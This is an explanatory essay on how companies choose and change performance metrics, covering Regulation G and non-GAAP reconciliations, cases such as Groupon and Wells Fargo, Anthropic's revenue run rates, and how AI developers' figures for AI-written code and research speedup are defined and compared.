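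The SEC objected and Groupon had to refile. The revised S-1 at first kept the measure, adding only that it was "not a valuation metric", but Groupon dropped it before its shares began trading.

Groupon's measure was a non-GAAP figure, not an operating metric, which helps explain why the Groupon case ended much faster than Twitter's miscount. Analysts could see the marketing costs in Groupon's reconciliation and complain about them within weeks.

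Ordinary investors may not notice when a company leaves unusual costs out of its adjusted profit. Lee and Curatola gave 159 MBA students an earnings announcement from an imaginary company. Some saw an adjusted profit with standard exclusions, such as share pay and the amortization of intangible assets. Others saw one that also excluded online marketing and customer acquisition costs, as a real company had done. Both versions included a full reconciliation. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their willingness to invest, or in how they rated the company's current performance and prospects. A sample this size can't rule out a modest effect, but the result suggests that a reconciliation mainly protects people who know which lines to look for.

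### Wells Fargo's cross-sell ratio

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, reported a "cross-sell" ratio, the average number of its products per household. A household with a checking account, a savings account and a credit card counted as three. The bank presented the ratio to investors as evidence that it was good at selling more to existing customers, and it set demanding sales targets for branch employees to match.

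Employees who couldn't honestly meet the targets began opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. These accounts raised the ratio without any change to its definition, because an unwanted account counted as much as one a customer used every day. In February 2020 the SEC fined the bank $500 million for misleading investors about the success of its sales strategy.

In the same month, the SEC brought a similar but milder case against Diageo, the drinks company. Facing a declining market and internal sales targets, employees of its North American subsidiary pressed distributors to buy more than they needed. Fry, Nau and O'Donnell (2020), in *SEC Charges Company for Key Performance Indicator Disclosure Failures*, explain that this raised Diageo's reported growth figures. The distributors did buy the bottles, whereas the Wells Fargo customers had never asked for their accounts. But a distributor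 with a full warehouse will order less next year, and Diageo hadn't told investors about that.

In both companies, the measure was probably decent before managers set targets for it. A developer that rewarded engineers for the share of their code that AI wrote could have the same problem.

### Run-rate revenue at Anthropic

A revenue run rate is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year, typically by multiplying the latest month by 12. AI companies like to quote it because they are growing so fast that last year's revenue understates their current size. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts two of Anthropic's announced run rates back into monthly revenue. A run rate of $47 billion meant about $3.9 billion a month, and the $65 billion announced in July 2026 meant about $5.4 billion.

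Outsiders had little to compare these numbers with until October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An amendment a week later added the third quarter. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, gives revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and $4.731 billion, $11.555 billion and $16.956 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. It estimates that the run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October.

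The table compares each run rate with revenue for the latest four full quarters at the time. The middle row also uses revenue for the first half of 2025, which *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives as $1.16 billion.

| Date of run rate | Run rate ($ billion) | Implied revenue per month ($ billion) | Revenue in latest four quarters ($ billion) | Run rate ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
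| End of 2025 | 9 | 0.75 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| July 2026 | 65 | 5.4 | 19.7 | 3.3 |
| End of October 2026 | 80 | 6.7 | 35.3 | 2.3 |

So someone who took the July figure for a year's revenue would have overestimated it by a factor of more than three. Nothing improper is needed to produce a gap like this. If revenue grows by a fraction g every month, the ratio of the run rate to the revenue of the last 12 months is:

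12 ÷ (1 + 1/(1+g) + 1/(1+g)² + … + 1/(1+g)¹¹)

The ratio of run rate to past revenue is 1 when a company is not growing. It is 1.3 with growth of 5 percent a month, 1.6 with 10 percent, and about 2.3 with 20 percent. The faster a company grows, the more its run rate exceeds its past revenue. Anthropic's ratio rose in the second quarter, when quarterly revenue grew by 144 percent, and fell in the third, when growth slowed to 47 percent.

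We can also check whether the run rates were accurate. Suppose monthly revenue grew at a steady pace from $5.4 billion in July to $6.7 billion in October. August would then have brought in about $5.8 billion and September $6.2 billion, for a third-quarter total of $17.4 billion. Anthropic reported $17.0 billion. The assumption of steady growth could easily explain a difference of 3 percent, so by this test Anthropic calculated its run rates honestly.

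The risk is that readers will treat a run rate as a forecast, when it is based on one month's revenue and holds only if customers keep spending. Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst whom Morningstar interviewed, described Anthropic's revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual. According to Sacra, 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. At the end of September the company had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it hadn't yet earned, which is small compared with $80 billion. The company also decides when to announce a run rate, and companies seldom announce one based on a bad month.

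Of the four mechanisms, this is closest to moving the baseline, because each announcement is based on a newer and bigger month. The choice of baseline affects growth rates even more. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 47 percent higher than in the previous quarter and about 12 times higher than a year earlier. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of whether growth is slowing.

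### Is it a bad sign when a company drops a metric?

If companies mostly dropped metrics to hide bad news, their results should get worse afterwards. *Moving Targets* (Cohen and Nguyen, 2024) looks for this pattern in 143,153 earnings calls from 4,848 companies between 2006 and 2020. In these calls, managers present quarterly results to analysts. The paper's illustrative example is a retailer that boasts of same-store sales growth for 16 quarters in a row, then talks about cost savings instead in the first quarter without growth.

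Their software listed the "targets" that managers mentioned in each call, such as iPhone sales or net income. The score for each call was the fraction of targets from the same quarter a year earlier that had disappeared:

moving targets = targets missing this year ÷ targets mentioned last year

Companies with high scores later had lower share returns than companies with low scores. The difference was largest, at up to 0.99 percentage points a month, for targets that managers had discussed three years in a row. It was also larger for non-financial targets, such as subscriber numbers, than for financial ones. Share prices barely moved on the day of the call, so investors seem to have missed the omission at first. When analysts asked about the missing target and the chief executive had to discuss it, the effect fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

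I would treat the size of these effects with some caution. The average score of 0.56 would mean that companies abandon more than half of their targets every year, which is hard to believe. *From Text to Alpha* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on the large companies in the S&P 100 from 2010 to 2024 and found that the most common "missing targets" under the original method were fragments such as "the %" and "a % increase". On this smaller sample, the original score didn't predict returns significantly. A score based on real metrics, picked out by a language model, did better, and the companies that dropped the most had risk-adjusted returns about 0.5 percentage points a month lower. But even this score didn't predict returns in a second test that controlled for other company characteristics.

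Levy (2024), in *Discussion*, raised a more basic objection to Cohen and Nguyen, which is that dropping a metric is not always bad. A company may stop talking about a product because a more profitable one has replaced it, or stop talking about losses because it has started to make money. Levy also pointed out that part of the difference in returns came from companies that rarely changed their targets and then did unusually well, so the finding may reflect steady companies as much as evasive ones.

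Cohen and Nguyen's own example supports the objection. Apple's managers mentioned the iPod constantly from 2006 to 2008, then less and less as its sales declined. By then the iPhone had become Apple's main product. If Apple had opened every call with iPod sales, it would have been consistent, but investors would have learned very little about the business. Twitter's timeline views are a similar case if daily use really was a better guide to advertising revenue.

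A change of metric is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is more worrying when the old measure had just started to fall, when the company doesn't mention the change, or when it refuses to answer questions about the measure it dropped. A company with a good reason for the change can easily remove most of the doubt by publishing both measures for a few quarters.

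## What did Regulation G change?

Regulation G required the reconciliation that exposed Groupon's marketing costs. Since the rule took effect in March 2003, US companies that publish adjusted earnings have had to show their adjustments, but they can still choose which adjustments to make. At first, fewer companies published adjusted earnings, and the costs they excluded were less likely to recur. Adjusted earnings later became more common than ever, and the recurring costs that companies exclude have since grown much larger.

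### From a warning to a rule

In December 2001, according to Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC's Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics*, the SEC warned companies that the laws against fraud also apply to adjusted figures in earnings releases. It settled the Trump Hotels case in January 2002. Enron had just collapsed, and in June 2002 WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a broad reform of company reporting, which President Bush signed on July 30. Section 401(b) directed the SEC to write rules for non-GAAP figures.

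The SEC proposed the rules in November 2002 and adopted them the following January. Its *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003) sets out the final version and shows that the agency dropped some stricter proposals after objections. The SEC had planned to ban adjusted earnings per share from documents filed with it. It had also planned to make companies file their earnings releases, which would have brought more legal liability and tougher rules. Critics warned that some companies might then stop publishing releases, so the SEC let them "furnish" the releases instead, a lighter form of submission.

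The SEC expected the new rule to cost companies very little. It estimated that each reconciliation would take a junior accountant half an hour and that a company would prepare about six a year.

### What a company has to do

Regulation G applies whenever a public company releases material information that includes a non-GAAP financial measure, even in a speech or a webcast. It doesn't apply to operating metrics such as subscriber numbers. The company must do three things:

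1. Present the most directly comparable GAAP measure. For an adjusted net profit, this is usually GAAP net income.
2. Reconcile the two measures, giving an amount for each difference. If the measure is a forecast, the company may leave out amounts that it can't obtain without unreasonable effort, but it must identify what is missing and how much that probably matters.
3. Avoid misleading people. The measure and the information around it must not contain a false statement of an important fact, or omit a fact that people need in order to understand the measure properly.

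Documents that companies file with the SEC, such as annual reports, must meet stricter requirements in Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, which governs much of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. The SEC extended some of these requirements to earnings releases, but not the outright bans.

| Requirement | Any public statement | Earnings release furnished to the SEC | Filed document |
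|---|---|---|---|
| Don't mislead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give the nearest GAAP measure and a reconciliation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give the GAAP measure equal or greater prominence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explain why the measure is useful to investors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Don't adjust for an item as "non-recurring" if a similar one occurred in the past two years or is likely in the next two | No | No | Yes |
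| Keep the measure out of the financial statements and their notes | No | No | Yes |

The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a list of staff answers last updated in December 2022, explains that the ban on excluding "non-recurring" items depends on how the company describes the item. A company that closes an office every year can't exclude the cost as non-recurring, but it may exclude it under another description if the result isn't misleading.

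The ban on putting these measures in the financial statements stops companies from presenting them as official figures. But it also keeps them out of the part of the report that auditors examine. A new international standard, IFRS 18, instead brings some of them into the audited part.

### Tarn's reconciliation in full

The earlier table for Tarn, the recipe app, ignored tax. Suppose Tarn has 10 million shares, pays 25 percent tax on profits and gets a tax credit on losses at the same rate. Its $6 million loss before tax then becomes a net loss of $4.5 million. In the same quarter last year it had a net loss of $3 million, paid its staff $6 million in shares and closed no offices.

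| $ million, except per share | This year | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP net loss | −4.5 | −3.0 |
| Add back: pay in shares | +7.0 | +6.0 |
| Add back: cost of closing an office | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Tax on these adjustments | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Adjusted net profit (non-GAAP) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| GAAP loss per share | −$0.45 | −$0.30 |
| Adjusted profit per share (non-GAAP) | $0.30 | $0.15 |

The table includes a tax line because Tarn would have owed more tax without the excluded costs. SEC staff want companies to show tax as a separate adjustment instead of reducing each of the other lines by its share of the tax. They also want the table to start with the GAAP figure, because starting with the company's own figure would make that figure too prominent.

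Tarn's press release would have the same problem because it opened with the adjusted profit, and the staff consider a non-GAAP measure more prominent if it comes before the GAAP one. Tarn also couldn't call its adjusted profit a "record" without describing the GAAP loss just as prominently.

The main benefit of the reconciliation is that investors don't have to accept Tarn's choices. The two columns show that the share pay came back and the office closure didn't. An investor who regards share pay as a real cost can add back only the office closure, after tax:

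−4.5 + 3.0 − 0.75 = −2.25

By that measure Tarn lost $2.25 million this year, down from $3 million last year, while its own figures show a profit that doubled. Regulation G doesn't require Tarn to publish the less flattering figures, but any investor can calculate them in a minute.

### Did the exclusions improve?

The early studies found that adjusted earnings became less common at first. Marques (2006) examined press releases by 361 S&P 500 companies from 2001 to 2003 and found a significant decline, even after controlling for other known reasons why companies publish adjusted earnings. Entwistle, Feltham and Mbagwu (2006) also found a decline among S&P 500 companies over those years, and Black and colleagues report that exclusions in that study became smaller too.

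Heflin and Hsu (2008) used the I/B/E/S database instead of press releases, which let them cover far more companies. They found some evidence that companies excluded one-time and recurring costs less often, and in smaller amounts, after Regulation G. Adjusted earnings also became modestly less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts.

A decline in the number of adjusted figures isn't clearly an improvement, since some of the companies that stopped reporting them may have been giving investors useful information. In *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008) instead examined whether the excluded costs recurred, much as Doyle and colleagues had done, using 104,954 company-quarters from 1998 to 2004. Each dollar of exclusions predicted 55 cents of expenses over the next four quarters before the SEC intervened, and 24 cents afterwards.

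They also found 28 companies that had often published adjusted earnings and then stopped. Before the SEC intervened, these companies had excluded costs that were more likely to recur than the costs other companies excluded. This suggests that the new scrutiny led some of the worst offenders to stop publishing adjusted earnings, although 28 companies is a small sample.

However, one kind of exclusion got worse after the intervention. "Special items" such as restructuring charges had mostly been true one-offs, but they became more likely to recur, while the other exclusions became less so. Kolev and colleagues suspect that managers had moved ordinary costs into special items, for example by counting normal severance pay as part of a restructuring. A cost labelled "restructuring" looks more legitimate in a reconciliation than one labelled "other". The companies that switched most from other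 exclusions to special items had the least reliable special items, which supports the researchers' suspicion.

Companies also excluded one-time gains less often. According to *The Disclosure of Non-GAAP Earnings Following Regulation G*, before the rule about 62 percent of companies with gains from lawsuits or insurance reported earnings per share without the gain, but only 34 percent did afterwards. A company that publishes no adjusted earnings has nothing to reconcile, so it can comply fully with the rule while reporting a GAAP profit that includes the gain.

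Companies were more likely to remove a gain when they also had a one-time loss to remove. Some managers may simply have wanted to avoid the extra work and legal risk of an adjusted figure, but that motive alone doesn't easily explain the pattern. The study concludes that some of the reporting was still opportunistic.

Black and colleagues read actual press releases from a longer period. After the reforms, managers were less likely to exclude recurring costs that analysts had left in. They also found some evidence that managers did this less often to reach a forecast they would otherwise have missed. Companies became less likely to exclude depreciation and amortization, but more likely to exclude interest, tax and share-based pay.

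### How much of this was due to the rule?

Regulation G applied to almost every US public company from the same day, so researchers had no similar group of unaffected companies for comparison. In the 16 months before it took effect, managers had also seen the SEC's warning, the Trump Hotels case, the big accounting scandals and the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made chief executives personally certify their companies' reports. Any of these could have made managers more cautious.

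Black and colleagues start their "after" period in July 2002, when Congress passed the Act, because they expected most companies to change then rather than wait for the SEC's rule. Kolev and colleagues attribute their results to "SEC intervention", which includes the 2001 warning. Regulation G may therefore account for only part of the drop from 55 cents to 24 between the two periods.

Changes in GAAP also complicate the comparison. A company that buys another for more than the value of its identifiable assets records the difference as goodwill. Companies used to write goodwill off gradually, over as long as 40 years, and many left this expense out of their adjusted earnings. SFAS 142, a new standard, ended these regular write-offs from 2002. A company that had excluded nothing else then had no reason to publish an adjusted figure, and a researcher could easily have attributed its stopping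 to Regulation G. Kolev and colleagues checked whether the new standard explained their finding about the 28 companies that stopped, and concluded that it probably didn't.

Another standard, SFAS 123R, made companies count share pay as an expense from 2005. Before then, many had only disclosed the cost in a footnote. Black and colleagues think the change partly explains why companies began to exclude share pay more often, since they had no need to exclude it when it wasn't in their GAAP earnings.

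Companies restructure and write down assets more in bad times, so some exclusions would probably have shrunk after the 2001 recession even if the SEC had done nothing.

The best evidence that the reconciliation itself made a difference is the shift towards special items. A rule that forces managers to list each exclusion would lead them to relabel ordinary costs as restructuring. Scandals might make managers more honest in general, but they wouldn't obviously cause that relabelling. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show how large the rule's effect was.

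### Looser guidance, then tighter

The decline in reporting of adjusted earnings didn't last. Ashby, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade Later*, studied about 230,000 company-quarters from 2003 to 2023, counting only adjusted earnings per share. In 2003, managers published this figure for 20 to 30 percent of companies. By 2015, they did so for 50 percent or more.

One likely reason is that SEC staff published more permissive guidance in 2010, indicating that a company could exclude some recurring costs if it provided a reconciliation and didn't call them non-recurring. Ashby and colleagues note that many people saw this as a relaxation. Black and colleagues describe the same guidance as a sign of renewed attention from the SEC, whose former chief enforcement accountant called non-GAAP measures a "fraud risk factor" that year. Both can be right, because the staff were allowing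 more exclusions while watching more closely. In 2013 the SEC set up a task force to look for misleading measures.

SEC staff tightened their guidance in May 2016. They warned that a measure could mislead if it excluded one-time charges but kept one-time gains, as Trump Hotels' had in 1999, or if the company changed its adjustments from one period to the next without explaining why.

SEC staff enforced this mainly through comment letters, in which they question a company about its disclosures and may ask it to change them. Nelson (2022), in *CorpFin staff issues new and revised C&DIs on non-GAAP financial measures*, recalls that the staff commented extensively in the months after the 2016 update.

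The letters had some effect. The share of companies whose managers published adjusted earnings per share fell in 2016 and later settled at about 43 percent. The excluded costs also became less likely to recur, but Ashby and colleagues found that this improvement soon faded. By the end of their sample, excluded costs were almost as likely to recur as in 2016.

In December 2022 the staff tightened the guidance again. They would now treat an operating expense as recurring even if it came up only occasionally and at irregular intervals. They also objected to companies that replace GAAP's accounting rules with their own. If Tarn sold annual subscriptions, for example, GAAP would have it spread the revenue over the year. An adjusted figure that counted all the revenue when it billed the customer could be misleading.

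The biggest change in principle was about disclosure. In its 2001 warning, the SEC indicated that an adjusted figure wouldn't be misleading if the company explained in plain English how it departed from GAAP and by how much. By 2022 the SEC's staff thought some measures could be so misleading that even detailed disclosure wouldn't fix them.

But they didn't require companies to use a particular measure. Their main example of a potentially misleading exclusion is a normal, recurring cash operating expense that a company needs to run its business. Groupon's online marketing would probably fit, but Tarn's share pay wouldn't, because it isn't a cash expense.

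### Fewer new reporters, bigger exclusions

Companies have used this freedom to make increasingly large adjustments, although adjusted earnings per share are no longer becoming more common. Ashby and colleagues found that the median recurring exclusion rose from 6 cents a share in 2013 to 13 cents in 2023, while total exclusions doubled from 11 cents to 22. Higher profits would explain some of this growth, but average GAAP earnings per share rose only from 22 cents in the first decade of the sample to 32 cents in the second.

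They collected 550 reconciliations by hand to see what companies were excluding. In the earlier decade, the biggest exclusions were mostly irregular ones, such as goodwill impairments (sudden write-downs of goodwill), unusual tax items and lawsuit settlements. Since 2013, share-based pay and the amortization of intangible assets have joined impairments among the largest. Each appears in more than a third of the recent reconciliations. More than a third also contain an exclusion that doesn't fit any common category, so the measures still aren't standard even though the format is.

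Reporting did improve in one respect. Managers are much less likely to publish an adjusted figure when analysts stick to GAAP. Such cases fell from 13.6 to 5.4 percent of all quarters with adjusted earnings. Researchers have usually taken agreement with analysts as a sign of quality, but it is a weaker sign now that the costs analysts exclude also tend to recur. Some of the agreement may mean that analysts have become more lenient.

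Companies can also avoid the rule by never stating an adjusted figure. In 2009 Harley-Davidson told analysts that a restructuring would cost $160 million to $190 million over two years, and its press release called these "one-time charges". The company gave no explicit forecast of adjusted earnings, so it had nothing to reconcile, but analysts could easily infer that they should leave the charges out.

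*Implicit Non-GAAP Earnings Guidance* (Kolev, Rodriguez-Vazquez and Wu, 2025) calls this implicit guidance. The paper covers companies in the S&P 1,500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US companies, from 2005 to 2021. Implicit guidance appeared in 26 percent of company-quarters, and explicit forecasts of adjusted earnings in 37 percent. Companies that gave only implicit guidance later received fewer SEC comment letters about non-GAAP measures. Analysts took these hints into account, though less than when a company also gave an explicit forecast.

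Regulation G made adjustments visible, so investors could undo the ones they disagreed with, but it left the choice of measure to the company. This visibility probably restrains managers most when an exclusion looks odd. Few people will be shocked that a company excludes share-based pay if all its competitors do too. A similar disclosure rule for AI speedup figures could expose a strange definition, but it wouldn't stop the whole industry from adopting a flattering one.

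### Has the SEC changed the rules since?

The SEC doesn't seem to have changed Regulation G or Item 10(e) in 2025 or 2026. Its staff issued no new interpretations in 2025, according to *SEC Officials* (Ho, 2025), a report from an accounting conference that December. The staff still often sent comment letters about misleading non-GAAP measures. An official told companies that they should generally remove a measure from their next filing if the staff object to it. She added that a measure isn't acceptable just because managers use it to run the business or investors expect it. According to KPMG's handbook *Non-GAAP financial measures* (April 2026), the rules have changed very little since 2003.

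The rules could still change, because the SEC is reviewing all of Regulation S-K, including Item 10(e). It asked for public comments in January 2026 and was most interested in specific ways to cut immaterial disclosures, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). So far it has concentrated on other parts of company reporting. In May it proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Its November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would amend six items of Regulation S-K, but not Item 10.

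## Which speedup figures have AI developers published, and how have the measures changed?

Regulation G doesn't apply to operating metrics, so it has never required AI developers to explain how they count code. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The evidence below comes mostly from Anthropic, with some figures from OpenAI.

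| Period | Figure | What it counts | Scope | Baseline | Computed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 67% more | Pull requests merged per engineer per day | Engineering teams | Undated, before staff used Claude Code as much | Anthropic |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Code written with Claude Code's assistance | Range across teams | None | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | About 80% | Code that AI authored or co-authored | Company's code | None | OpenAI |
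| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines attributed to Claude | Code merged into production | Low single digits before February 2025 | Anthropic |
| By June 2026 | 90% or more | Code written by Claude | Includes scripts and experimental code | None | Anthropic's leaders, as an estimate |
| Second quarter 2026 | 8 times | Lines merged per engineer per day | Merged code | 2024 | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | 26% | Work that Claude "leads" | AI research and development | Under 1% in February | Anthropic, with Claude as the rater |
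| August 2026 | 3.1 | Agent workdays per human workday | Research organization | Below 1 before June | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | 6 to 1 | Agents' hours compared with employees' hours | Interactive agents | None | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Code contributions written by Claude | Company's codebase | None | Anthropic |
| Third quarter 2026 | Over 45 times | Code contributed per engineer per day | Company's codebase | 2024 daily average | Anthropic |

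The developers computed all of these figures themselves. METR made the main outside estimate, which was of the pace of progress rather than the amount of code.

Anthropic published its figures for different readers. In December 2025, it reported on a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers (Anthropic, 2025). The January figures appeared in *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, which announced a feature that lets customers track their own engineers in the same way. In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a piece for governments and the public about the prospect of AI designing its own successor. The last two figures come from the company's S-1 and its amendments, which are for investors.

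### OpenAI and the other developers

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that OpenAI's models were writing or helping to write about the same share of its code as Claude was of Anthropic's. By September OpenAI was emphasizing other measures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how much its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that can write and run code for long stretches without help.

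OpenAI's main figure is the ratio of agents' running time to human labor. In mid-August its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day that a person worked. This measures effort, so a day an agent spends on a hopeless approach counts as much as a day it spends fixing a serious bug. OpenAI also reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It noted that it also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

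OpenAI acknowledged that these numbers have limits. It said the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how it relates to research progress. Its "researchers" include managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI also tried to measure whether agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, and found that success rates had generally risen since January. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

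Anthropic has published a similar ratio of agent time to human time. By August, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). The two companies' ratios don't show that Anthropic uses agents twice as heavily as OpenAI, because OpenAI's covers only its research organization and Anthropic's covers only interactive agents.

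Google, Microsoft and Meta have also given figures for AI's share of their code, but the best-known ones are too old to compare with Anthropic's figures for 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Six months later he said the share was well over 30 percent, but described it as code in which people had accepted AI suggestions. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated the share at 20 to 30 percent for some projects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that AI would do perhaps half of the company's development within a year.

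### Who wrote the code, and which code?

The share of Anthropic's code written "with Claude Code assistance" was 70 to 90 percent in January. The later figures, over 80 percent in May and over 90 percent in September, are for code that Claude wrote, so the three figures don't establish steady growth.

Suppose Claude writes 60 of the 100 lines of code in a session with an engineer at Tarn, the recipe app. Tarn's code share is 100 percent if it counts everything from the session as assisted, but 60 percent if it counts only the lines Claude wrote. Anthropic's change from assisted to authored code therefore probably made its measure stricter, whereas a company trying to inflate its figures would have made the measure looser. The January figure was also a range across teams, while the May figure covered the whole company, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how much the share rose from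 January to May.

Scope also explains why the May figure, which covers only production code, was lower than the 90 percent or more that Anthropic's leaders had given. Anthropic noted the difference in a footnote and argued that the lower figure was conservative. Its tracing system misses some of the code Claude wrote, and the lines not traced to Claude include files generated by other software, which no person wrote either.

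The September figure of over 90 percent was for contributions to the company's codebase, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the amended S-1. If "codebase" means the same production code as in May, Claude went from writing about four lines for every line from another source to about nine. If it also includes scripts and experimental code, the share may not have changed, because Anthropic's leaders were already saying 90 percent before June.

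News reports obscured these distinctions. The Decoder's headline on the June report gave the share as over 90 percent, omitting the restriction to production code that yielded the lower figure. When Anthropic filed its S-1, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gave the figure as 90 percent of Claude's own code, while Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) gave it as 90 percent of Anthropic's code. Someone reading only the headlines would think that nothing had changed between June and November, or that Claude was writing nearly all of its own code.

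Outsiders who want to test a claim about the share of code written by AI must first decide which code to count. When Redwood Research assessed the claim that AI was writing 90 percent of the code, it counted what engineers commit to the relevant repositories, according to a commenter on its post. That is a sensible choice, but the result depends on which repositories are considered relevant.

### From code changes to lines of code

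Anthropic's first measure of output per engineer was the number of pull requests merged per day. A pull request is a set of code changes that an engineer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the shared code. A pull request can be as small as a typo correction or as large as a whole feature.

In January Anthropic reported 67 percent more merged pull requests per engineer, and in June it reported eight times as many lines of code. The January increase is relative to an undated time when staff used Claude Code less, while the June figure compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Because the periods differ, the two figures can't be used to check each other or to conclude that the average pull request grew to about 4.8 times its earlier length (8 ÷ 1.67).

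Switching from counting pull requests to counting lines of code probably made the growth look bigger. AI can easily make a pull request longer, but someone still has to review each one, and review is already a bottleneck. The number of pull requests should therefore rise more slowly than the number of lines.

Anthropic seemed to consider pull requests, which it stopped featuring, a better measure than lines of code. In January it called pull requests an incomplete measure of speed but a close proxy for what engineering teams care about, such as releasing features and fixing bugs. In June it questioned its own eightfold figure on the grounds that lines of code measure quantity over quality. The June report would have been more useful if it had also updated the pull request figure.

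There are also innocent reasons to count lines of code rather than pull requests. Early AI tools suggested a few lines at a time, whereas later agents could write whole files, and a count of pull requests doesn't reflect that change in size. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write. If so, its engineers have less reason to pad their code than Wells Fargo's staff had to open unwanted accounts.

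The amount of code has also risen outside AI companies. According to the June report, GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Some of that growth may come from new users and automated accounts, so few people would conclude that the world's programmers had become 14 times as productive.

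### Are eight times and 45 times the same measure?

The eightfold figure is for the second quarter of 2026 and the 45-fold figure is for the third. Both compare the amount of code per engineer per day with a 2024 baseline, so it is natural to read them as part of the same series.

If the two figures are comparable, output per engineer rose from eight to 45 times the baseline in a single quarter, a 5.6-fold increase. The earlier eightfold rise took about six quarters, since Anthropic reports that output stayed flat until the end of 2024. That is average growth of about 41 percent a quarter. At that rate, the increase from eight to 45 would have taken five quarters.

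A jump this large is possible because agent use was growing very fast over the summer. OpenAI's agents did less work than its researchers before June and three times as much by mid-August. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August.

We can also check whether the code shares and the output figures fit together. Call each engineer's daily output in 2024 one unit. Claude wrote very little of the code then, so nearly all of that unit came from people or from other software. For later periods:

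code not written by Claude = output multiple × (1 − code share)

With the June figures, the code that Claude didn't write comes to 8 × 0.2, or 1.6 units. With the S-1 figures, it comes to 45 × 0.1, or about 4.5 units, if Claude's share was only just over 90 percent. That code would then have almost tripled in a few months, while engineers were supposedly typing less and less. For it to have stayed at 1.6 units, Claude's share would have to be about 96 percent, which is consistent with "over 90 percent". Another possibility is that the rest is mostly automatically generated files, which would grow along with everything else. The figures are therefore compatible, but only if people write much less of the code than "over 90 percent" suggests.

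The measure may also have changed. The June figure was for lines merged, while the S-1 figure was for code contributed to the codebase, which could be a wider category. The type of average may differ too. The body of the June report describes the "typical" engineer, which suggests a median, though its introduction refers to engineers "on average". The amended S-1 compares daily averages.

The mean can be much higher than the median if a few people use agents far more than everyone else. Suppose nine engineers each produce eight times the 2024 level, and the tenth, running a large team of agents, produces 378 times that level. The median is eight times the 2024 level, but the mean is (9 × 8 + 378) ÷ 10, or 45 times. The example is extreme, but heavy users are common. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day, compared with just over $600 for the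 median researcher.

The inconsistent baseline is a smaller problem. The June report's introduction compares current output with 2021–2025, while the body uses 2024, and *RSI Is the New AGI* uses the first quarter of 2023. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the choice among those years makes little difference. Including 2025 matters a bit more. If output doubled that year, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and an eightfold rise over 2024 would be a 6.7-fold rise over that average.

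On this evidence, the figures of eight times and 45 times are better treated as two different measures that share a baseline year. Some of the increase is surely real, but the two figures are not a sound basis for calculating a quarterly growth rate. Anthropic could show how much of the increase is real by publishing a figure for the second quarter of 2026 calculated the same way as the one for the third.

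### What does it mean for Claude to "lead" research?

Anthropic's September rating uses a scale from Epoch AI instead of counting code. Epoch AI had divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI could automate it. The tasks fall into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. OpenAI used the same task list for its own analysis.

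Anthropic's list of tasks is much longer, with 378 categories at the most detailed level, according to IT之家. Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where a person sets the goal with a high-level instruction and then only supervises while the AI does most of the work.

| Level in August 2026 | Share of work |
|---|---|
| 5: fully autonomous | 0% |
| 4: Claude leads | 26% |
| 3: Claude collaborates | More than 64% |
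| 0 to 2: less AI involvement | Less than 10% |

Claude could write over 90 percent of the code and lead only about a quarter of the work because a lot of research isn't coding. At OpenAI, for example, high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents produced. Claude can also write a lot of code for a task without leading it, if a researcher has to keep correcting the approach.

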